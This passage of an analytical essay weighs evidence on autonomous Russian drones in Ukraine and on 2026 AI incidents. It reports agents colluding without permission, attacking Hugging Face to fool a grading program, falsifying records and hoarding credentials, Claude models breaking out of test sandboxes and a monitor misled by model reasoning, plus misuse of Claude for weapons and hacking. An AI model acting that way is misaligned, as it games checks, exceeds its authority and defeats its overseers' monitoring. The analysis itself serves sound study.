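The physical evidence is incomplete, however. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports that debris from the petrol station also contained an Nvidia computer, but readers have to trust the Ukrainian examiners on this. It is reasonable to assume that drones flying together in radio silence had the same equipment, though radio-monitoring records would make the assumption safer.

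Nvidia, which gains nothing from the story, confirmed from photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin but could not confirm what the computer was doing. Ukraine does have an interest, because it wants to expose attacks on civilians and cut off Russia's supply of chips. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, acknowledged that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that also select targets by themselves. Officials would have had little reason to admit this if they had invented a Russian crime.

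People made the most important decision when they programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. The experts believe that the drone then picked out the propane tanks, so whether software chose the target depends on whether "the target" means the station or a tank.

A practical test of these descriptions is whether the drone would have attacked propane tanks at another station if it had passed them on the way. If so, it was selecting targets from a general class, and the Pentagon and the ICRC would both have good grounds to call it an autonomous weapon. If it began to search only at the programmed station, it was closer to an accurate guided missile. The answer might be in the code, but the published findings cover only the types of target.

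The strike alone is not enough to establish whether software chose the target, because propane tanks stay in place and a planner could have marked them on a satellite photograph. To rule this out, the examiners would have to show that the pictures stored on the computer were used only for navigation and that none was of the tanks.

The drone also seems to have missed. The Insider reports that it failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded nearby, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall. So even if software chose the propane tanks as the target, it did not choose the three people who died. They died because Russians sent a bomb to a petrol station in a city and the software steered it badly. Human pilots also hit walls, and the bomb might have killed more people if it had exploded among the tanks.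 The case is poor evidence of how well software tells lawful targets from unlawful ones.

### What "first documented case" means

Bondar called the July strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, according to The Insider. Yet in April she had written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true, because casualties include the wounded and her study does not describe an incident in which the V2U killed a named civilian. Its account of the seven drones in May 2025 mentions civilians at the scene but does not say whether any died. The Zaporizhzhia case has a date, a place, three names and recovered computers. It is probably the first that investigators have documented in this detail, but civilians may have died in earlier cases.

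The description also covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths, so it does not conflict with Kokhanovskyy's story about Russian soldiers. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports a broader claim, that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is doubtful because it also covers soldiers. At Beskrestnov's rate of 30 to 50 a day, Russia launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us in a month. If even a small share chose their own targets, some had probably killed soldiers long before July 2026.

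Such deaths would be hard to document. A drone that explodes as intended leaves little to examine, and soldiers under fire rarely check whether it carried a modem. Investigators learn most from drones that fail. The true number of cases is therefore probably higher than the known number, though nobody can say by how much.

### The Libyan precedent

Journalists had announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon once before. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces supporting the Libyan government had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating soldiers near Tripoli in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked the soldiers. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

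The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that can attack by itself or under a pilot's control. The panel did not specify which mode the crews used, and its use of "or" leaves unclear which of the weapons attacked whom. As KPBS (2021) pointed out, the report also did not explicitly say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) included the same caution beneath its headline, but its opening sentence said that a drone able to select targets on its own had attacked soldiers, which could be true even if a pilot had controlled the drone throughout.

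The Libyan evidence concerns only what the weapon could do, so it is weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where examiners could at least show that the drones had no antenna.

### How far to believe each claim

In the table, "established" means that physical evidence supports a claim and outsiders have checked part of it. "Probable" means that the claim explains the physical evidence better than any alternative, but important parts of the case depend on information from one side in the war. "Only claimed" means that the claim rests on someone's word or an ambiguous text.

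| Claim | Judgement | What could overturn or confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia has used attack drones that carry a camera and computer but no radio link to a pilot | Established | A hidden receiver in the recovered drones |
| The later V2Us select their own targets | Probable | Full analysis of the recovered software |
| Software, without a pilot, steered the Zaporizhzhia drone and picked out the propane tanks | Probable | Radio records, the fatal drone's wreckage and the stored pictures |
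| Autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in 2024 | Only claimed | Footage from before and after, or the unit's records |
| A Kargu-2 killed someone in Libya without a pilot's decision | Only claimed | Records of the mode in which the crew used it |

Ukraine could do most to strengthen the Zaporizhzhia case, because its examiners already have the computer. They could let independent engineers run the code on recorded video of several petrol stations to see whether it targets tanks anywhere or only at the place where people sent the drone.

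## Whether drone autonomy is evidence of a wider loss of control

People who cite Ukraine in arguments about AI catastrophe reason from something that has probably happened, software choosing a target, to something far larger that has not. For a catastrophe to come about through loss of control, people would have to hand important decisions to AI systems, the systems would have to do something their operators did not want, the operators would have to fail to stop them, and the harm would have to be enormous. If a, b, c and d are the chances of these four things, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the catastrophe is

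a × b × c × d.

The drones are mainly evidence about *a*, the probability that people will hand over such decisions, which cannot exceed 1. Someone who put *a* at 80 per cent before learning about the drones should raise the total by at most a quarter. Someone who put it at 20 per cent might multiply the total by as much as five. The drones should therefore matter most to people who thought no army would let software choose what to attack.

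### Competition and human decisions

Amy McAuliffe, who studies weapons technology, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting decisions", including decisions about how much force to use and how to spare civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, says that autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly operate there within a few years.

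Gerald Mako explains in Small Wars Journal how this could happen even if most governments would rather keep people in charge. Once one army shows that autonomous attacks work, its rivals are under pressure to adopt them. Commanders at the front may also start to treat autonomy as a necessity before their superiors have approved it.

The pressure to automate depends on how good the software is. An army has a military reason to let software choose targets only if doing so saves more in pilots and drones than it loses through the software's mistakes. In 2025 the Ukrainian forces that Bondar interviewed evidently thought the losses would be greater, since they kept a person in charge of the decision to strike. Competition has even increased human control in one respect, because many crews have responded to jamming by using fibre-optic cable instead of AI.

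The war therefore supports a narrower claim, that competition leads people to hand decisions to software where it does the job well enough. That should still worry people who expect AI to become better than humans at most work. But the rivalry between AI companies, which already say they cannot slow down alone, is more direct evidence of how companies will behave than the war is. An army can also go back to piloted drones after a war, whereas a company that had let AI run its research for years might no longer employ people who could take over.

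### What the software was trained to detect

When a crew wants to destroy "an enemy fuel truck", they mean a truck that the enemy is using and that has no clinic beside it. A recognition model learns only which visual patterns match the label "fuel truck". In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the model's list of targets apparently included propane tanks, regardless of who owned them. Stuart Russell's argument about catastrophe begins with the same kind of fault, an objective that leaves out something people care about.

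However, a recognition model makes fewer mistakes as it improves, and engineers can train it to tell a military fuel truck from a civilian one. Russell argues that an incomplete objective instead becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable, because a better planner finds more ways to achieve the objective at the expense of whatever it omits.

A boat-racing video game offers a closer example of Russell's problem. Researchers trained an agent, a program that takes actions to reach a goal, to play the game. The agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, as OpenAI recalls in its account of the Hugging Face incident. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A drone that mistakes a bush for a tank has made an error, not found a clever way to raise its score, and better training would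 probably have prevented the mistake.

### Slaughterbots and drones in very large numbers

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which armies develop tiny autonomous drones that fly up to a person's head and detonate an explosive. Terrorists soon get hold of them and carry out mass killings around the world. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2017) that the film was "very much science fiction".

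Scharre accepted that engineers could build such a drone. He doubted that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, or that terrorists could obtain them and organise attacks on that scale, and he thought someone would probably find a defence. After Russell and others replied point by point, Scharre answered in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will follow, because much depends on politics and on how institutions react. He also noted that several non-state groups had just launched attacks with many drones at once.

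The war has since shown that states will make small, cheap drones by the million and use them to hunt individual soldiers. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) counts more than 450 companies developing such drones in Ukraine. It describes a 40-kilometre-wide zone between the two armies where drones attack any person or vehicle that moves. People probably still pilot most of the drones there, though the article attributes the zone to autonomous systems.

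Scharre was right about defences, at least for soldiers. Jamming, nets and interceptor drones stop a large share of attacks, and most ordinary FPV drones miss. But the width of the zone shows how much danger troops still face even with all three defences, and few civilians have any of them. The war provides less evidence about his doubts over terrorists, because both armies have factories, trained crews and state support.

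The film's scenario depends on autonomy because the number of pilots limits how many attacks can happen at once. Ukraine's 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025 come to about 2,200 a day, and a person flew or at least launched nearly every drone involved. An army that stored a month of Ukraine's full production capacity, about 670,000 drones, could not find enough pilots to fly them all on the same day. If the drones needed no pilots and one in ten hit something, there would be 67,000 hits. Nobody has shown that an army could launch that many drones so quickly, but an attack even a tenth of that size on a city would be mass killing. Replacing pilots with software trained to recognise people would also remove the chance that a pilot refuses an order to kill civilians.

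This would count as an AI catastrophe because of the number of deaths, but nobody would have lost control, and the people who launched the drones would have got what they wanted. Of the arguments that use the war in Ukraine to warn of catastrophe, this one is closest to what has happened there. It supports limits on autonomous weapons rather than rules for AI laboratories.

### Escalation at machine speed

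Automated forces might also start or widen a war that neither side wants. Mako compares this to a "flash crash". In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then mostly recovered.

Automation can leave people very little time to stop fighting from growing, though it does not by itself make it grow. Suppose two forces face each other across a border, and each answers every ten attacks with twelve. After 20 exchanges, the number of attacks has grown 38 times. If commanders take a day over each exchange, that growth takes nearly three weeks, which leaves time for telephone calls between the capitals. If software takes a minute over each, it takes 20 minutes. But if each side answers every ten attacks with only eight, the attacks die away at any speed.

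The share market also had exchanges that could intervene. Prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades. No neutral body can halt two armies in the same way, and nobody can undo a strike.

Ukraine is a poor test of this danger. The two armies were already at war and attack about as often as they can, so they have little room to escalate. People also have to carry nearly every drone to its launch site, which limits the pace of attacks to what the crews can manage. The risk would be greater in a tense peace between countries with automated defences, and greatest if those defences were connected to nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and reported a malfunction. If the response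 had been automatic, nobody would have been able to make that judgment. This is a serious reason to keep people in charge of some decisions, but it rests on reasoning and on other crises, with almost no evidence from the drones in Ukraine.

### What a drone cannot do

A recognition model takes in an image and outputs a label, a position and a confidence score. It does not plan ahead, and it cannot persuade people or write new programs. The drone that carries it usually flies for minutes and then destroys itself, and nothing it did on that flight changes how the next drone behaves unless engineers retrain the software.

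Above all, an autonomous drone usually does what its commander wants. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Scharre said that autonomous weapons did not mean robots building and launching other robots, and that "at some level a human is always involved". He said that autonomy changes where the human is involved. If the story is true, the crews near Bakhmut wanted to kill Russian soldiers and sent drones to do it. Deaths caused by such drones are evidence that commanders delegate the choice of target and are willing to accept the consequences, but not that a machine has defied the people who made it.

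A drone without a radio link fits half the definition of loss of control, because nobody can stop it. But the crew accepted this before launch, much as a gunner accepts that he cannot call back a shell. The crew fully loses control only if the software attacks the wrong target.

### Agents that acted without authorisation

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents that have much more to do with loss of control than drone autonomy does. They involved general-purpose models working as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Testers were measuring how well the agents could break into computers, so they had turned off safeguards that protect the versions customers use.

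In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

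The agents' written reasoning suggests that most joined the attack to learn how a program marked the exercises, so they could trick it into passing them. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the marking program. The effort was pointless because the program did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

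According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI said its customers' data and products were not affected, and there are no reports of physical injuries. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

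Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

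Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

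### Faulty tests, or a warning

A sceptic can say that these were badly run experiments. The companies told their models to hack into computers, removed the usual safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. In July Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in how the tests were set up rather than in how the models tend to behave. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

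The damage was also limited and repairable. Software escaped its maker's control long before modern AI. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. Engineers removed it within days. OpenAI's own tests suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped greatly in July. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, agents tried to compromise computer systems less than a hundredth as often. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

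Several findings count against this reading. Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation after a longer investigation. In the later assessment, it reports that when it reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. An unreleased Anthropic research model did stop once it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

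A wrongly connected cable cannot explain the British results either, since the testers meant the model to have internet access. The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent, if the runs were independent. Anthropic's first search found misbehaviour in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The gap between the two rates suggests that test conditions matter a great deal, and neither figure measures how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

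Some of the agents at OpenAI also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but cited the goal as a reason to continue. Others refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. These agents were not typical, since they had already broken the rule about working alone, but their joining shows how readily they adopted goals from one another. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

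OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access, passwords and information that might help the group later. People who fear an AI catastrophe have long predicted this, because they think a capable system will seek power as a means to almost any goal, even one as trivial as a test score. Critics could fairly call the prediction theoretical until 2026.

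The same theory predicts that a system will resist being switched off, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information. This is consistent with Russell's example of the coffee robot, which stays on only to fetch the coffee, but it shows that these agents did not value their own survival above everything else. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

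Newer models do better in tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 behaved as well outside tests, this would be an ordinary engineering success. However, Mythos 5.2 also wrote that it suspected a test more often than almost any earlier Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

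Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of the three outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last warning.

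OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot", which seems fair as long as nobody mistakes the warning for the catastrophe. Under the definition of loss of control, the agents clearly acted outside what their operators had authorised, but it is less clear whether the operators could readily stop them. OpenAI could end the runs once it understood what was happening, but it took more than a week to find that out. On a different danger, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

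### Where each kind of evidence helps

| What a catastrophe through loss of control requires | Drones in Ukraine | Agent incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over important decisions | Strong support for the choice of target, in a small share of attacks | Some support, since companies let agents work for hours or days without close supervision |
| The system does what its operators did not want | Weak support, from errors of recognition | Strong support, though in tests without the usual safeguards |
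| The operators fail to stop it | Weak support, since crews give up the link knowingly | Partial support, since discovery was late but people could still end the runs |
| The harm is enormous | Conceivable if an army used autonomous drones in very large numbers, but on purpose | No direct support |

The argument for catastrophe needs all four conditions to be true of the same system, so the strongest entries from each row can't simply be added together. The drones can kill but have no plans that their crews would need to resist. The agents made plans and ignored their limits, but they had no weapons, and the companies could switch them off. Anyone who uses both to argue for catastrophe has to explain how a system with the agents' abilities could gain control of something as dangerous as a weapon, and why people could not then take it back.

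## What general-purpose AI models have added to weapons and attacks

A person can also deliberately use a general-purpose model to help develop a weapon, which is misuse rather than loss of control. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a team in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones meant to choose their own targets. The case connects general-purpose models with the drone war in Ukraine.

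A report like this can show that somebody tried to misuse a model without showing that the model helped or that anyone was harmed. Companies can find attempts in their own records. Measuring how much a model helped, which researchers call uplift, requires comparing people who had the model with similar people who did not. Harm usually leaves evidence outside the company, such as a stolen database or a bomb crater.

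### Six weapons projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, a kind of misuse that Anthropic had not reported before. In all six, people used Claude for programming, research or clerical work, and Claude never controlled a weapon.

| Where the users were | What they used Claude for | Latest known result |
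|---|---|---|
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses, while hiding who would receive them | Tender documents, requests for quotes and an order described as shipped |
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, which apparently failed |
| China | A proposal and control software for a weapon against torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
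| China | Software that ranks radars and air-defence sites as targets | Twelve versions, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| China | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings written for senior officials |

The group in Yemen came closest to using a weapon. It was working on a guided rocket and a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once in place of a team of software engineers, and within hours of a failed launch, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban may have slowed the programme but probably did not end it.

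Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. This counts against the fear that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a missile engineer. It is less reassuring about armed groups that have rockets but too few programmers, because software may be what they lack.

### The Russian drone swarm

Anthropic believes the drone developers were a small team of freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not part of the Russian state. They had ties to a regional university and to a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. Anthropic could not verify their claim to have money from the Ministry of Defence and two state technology funds. The company linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. The weapons project, which the team called DronDoc or Serafim, began in mid-May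 2026.

The team wanted a group of FPV drones that could share information and continue the mission after some were lost. A small language model on board would decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return to base. Other programs would recognise targets, steer the drone into them and give the order to detonate. The developers trained the recognition model on footage of the fighting in Ukraine. They sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", and one of the target types was "person". The design did not require anyone to approve an attack. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's proposed treaty would ban it because it could target people.

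Claude wrote and tested much of this code, but Claude itself would not have run on the drones. The developers ran the software in a simulator and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In demonstrations, they repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target. The project was more than an idea on paper, but it was far from a swarm that can find soldiers through smoke and jamming. LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the system worked or was used in combat.

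The attempt is well documented, and no harm from it is known. Claude evidently did work that a programmer would otherwise have had to do, but nobody knows how long the team would have needed without Claude, or whether the team would have given up. Russia did not depend on this project for autonomous drones, since the V2U drones recovered in late 2025 probably already selected their own targets. But Claude may have reduced the number of people needed to try. If a few freelancers can attempt what once took a design bureau, more groups will attempt it.

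The case also complicates the objection that rules on general-purpose models have nothing to do with drones, because such rules could affect the tool developers use to write the small programs a drone carries.

### Weapons tasks in a simulator

On the day it published the threat report, Anthropic also released test results that help explain why weapons developers want these models. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked models to write flight software for a simulated drone. In one test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, which was marked for the software in the first camera image. The software had to fly the drone into the vehicle, as terminal guidance does in Ukraine. Each model had 12 launches per trial and could correct its code after each launch.

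| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages are the share of launches that hit the vehicle. They include early launches, made while a model was still finding errors in its software, so the finished software may hit more often. But no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys, and a Russian truck near the front may be all three. In a separate navigation test, Opus 5 brought about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when the satellite signal dropped out. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, where a false signal sent the drone off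 course.

The simulated scenery was also much simpler than a real battlefield, and the researchers did not measure uplift. They argue that the scores are a minimum because a real developer could search the internet, reuse existing programs and correct the model's errors. That is reasonable, but such a developer often would not need the model. Ukrainian manufacturers, for example, can buy a guidance module for about $150. A model that writes guidance software therefore helps most where people cannot buy a module or need to adapt one to an unusual weapon.

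Models did better at working out where photographs were taken. Given 6,000 outdoor photographs without location data, Mythos Preview placed half of them within 37 kilometres of the right spot. Champion players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from pictures, have a median error of 151 kilometres, though on different pictures. An intelligence service could use this ability to narrow down where someone lives or works. The researchers did not test whether a model could locate a soldier in the field quickly enough for an attack.

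Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, asked 15 models to write software for a drone that would find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic reports that on four of the five parts of the job, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as software that people had developed with AI's help. On a real drone, the model's software followed the person well once it had found them, but it could not move the drone between rooms by itself. This was because it had built a faulty map of the office and flew the drone into a wall that it mistook for a doorway.

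### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon is older than these cases, and the possible harm is far greater. Researchers can partly test this fear by giving AI to some beginners and not to others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

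Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. They are compatible with AI having cut the chance of success to a quarter or raised it 2.6-fold. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds.

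The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that AI made success less likely. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading instructions.

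AI helped much more with biology problems on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the beginners had ample time. The two studies used AI models of roughly the same age, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 suggests that a model's score on written questions is a poor guide to how well its users can do hands-on work.

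This is the best evidence so far for people who call the biological danger speculative. Specialists had overestimated it too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this survey that a beginner would have a 12 per cent chance of completing the core tasks with the internet and a 27 per cent chance with AI.

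### Why the trial cannot settle the matter

The models in the trial were mostly those available in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models and people's skill in using them will both improve. By the time they published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, companies had released several newer models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), observes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. A government that waited for such studies before regulating would be relying on evidence about older models.

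The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so real work is harder than the test. It included only beginners. A state weapons programme already employs trained biologists, who can recognise a model's wrong answers and may get much more from it than a student can.

Anthropic's own assessment has changed for this reason. Its September report says that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The report does not find that its current models can give such help, but Anthropic can no longer offer the same assurance about them and has put stronger restrictions on them. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers an earlier Anthropic report, which found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons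 in some tests where they operated a computer.

Anthropic also describes five real cases of worrying biological research. In one, a user asked for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily. A military institute would do the work. Anthropic's filter blocked those requests. In another, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could use only the company's weakest models, which mostly did clerical work and helped with planning. In a third, Opus 5 produced a complete grant application on poxviruses for a user in about an hour.

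The users in these five cases were working scientists, and the same experiments can serve vaccine research, so it would be wrong to count the cases as five attempts to build a weapon. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. For biology, then, it is uncertain whether these cases were even attempts to build a weapon, the measured help to beginners is modest and the measurements are out of date, and nobody has linked an AI model to a biological attack.

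### Break-ins, thefts and drone secrets

Hackers have already done harm with general-purpose AI models. The most extensive campaign in the September report targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), Anthropic's evidence matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the United States and Britain link to Russian intelligence. The hackers used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting the stolen data. In a separate operation in North Africa, they took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency.

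Drone technology was one of their main interests. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. An army could use such information to improve its own drones or find ways to fool the enemy's. Whether Russia has done either is unknown, but the theft could matter more to the war than the freelancers' unfinished swarm.

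AI has helped ordinary criminals too. In about 34 hours, members of a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms took more than 2,100 digital access keys belonging to over 40 organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes Anthropic as saying that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". The year before, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a Chinese state-sponsored operation against roughly 30 targets, with only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

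It is still difficult to say how much of this harm AI caused. Midnight Blizzard and the ransom group were both stealing data before they had Claude. If AI multiplies the amount that a group steals by *u*, the share of the theft due to AI is

1 − 1/*u*.

AI would account for a third of the losses if it made a group one and a half times as productive, and for 80 per cent if it made the group five times as productive. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, which suggests a high value of *u*. But this is its investigators' judgement, and nobody has tested hackers in a trial like the one with beginners in biology.

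The number of attempts is an even weaker measure of harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About two thirds had used AI to write harmful software, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after breaking in, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Many of the people using those accounts may never have damaged anything, and one skilled group can do more harm than hundreds of careless ones.

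The newest models are probably more capable than those the criminals used. None of these hacking campaigns involved Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 sometimes affected real organisations without anyone asking it to. Someone who deliberately asked it to might achieve more. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first, so better models will not necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

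### Companies as witnesses

Most evidence of real misuse comes from Anthropic, which sees the conversations but has a stake in how people interpret them. A story about Claude designing missiles makes the product look powerful and the company look vigilant. In the same report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude. The company also wants democracies to protect their lead in AI chips. WDBO notes that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

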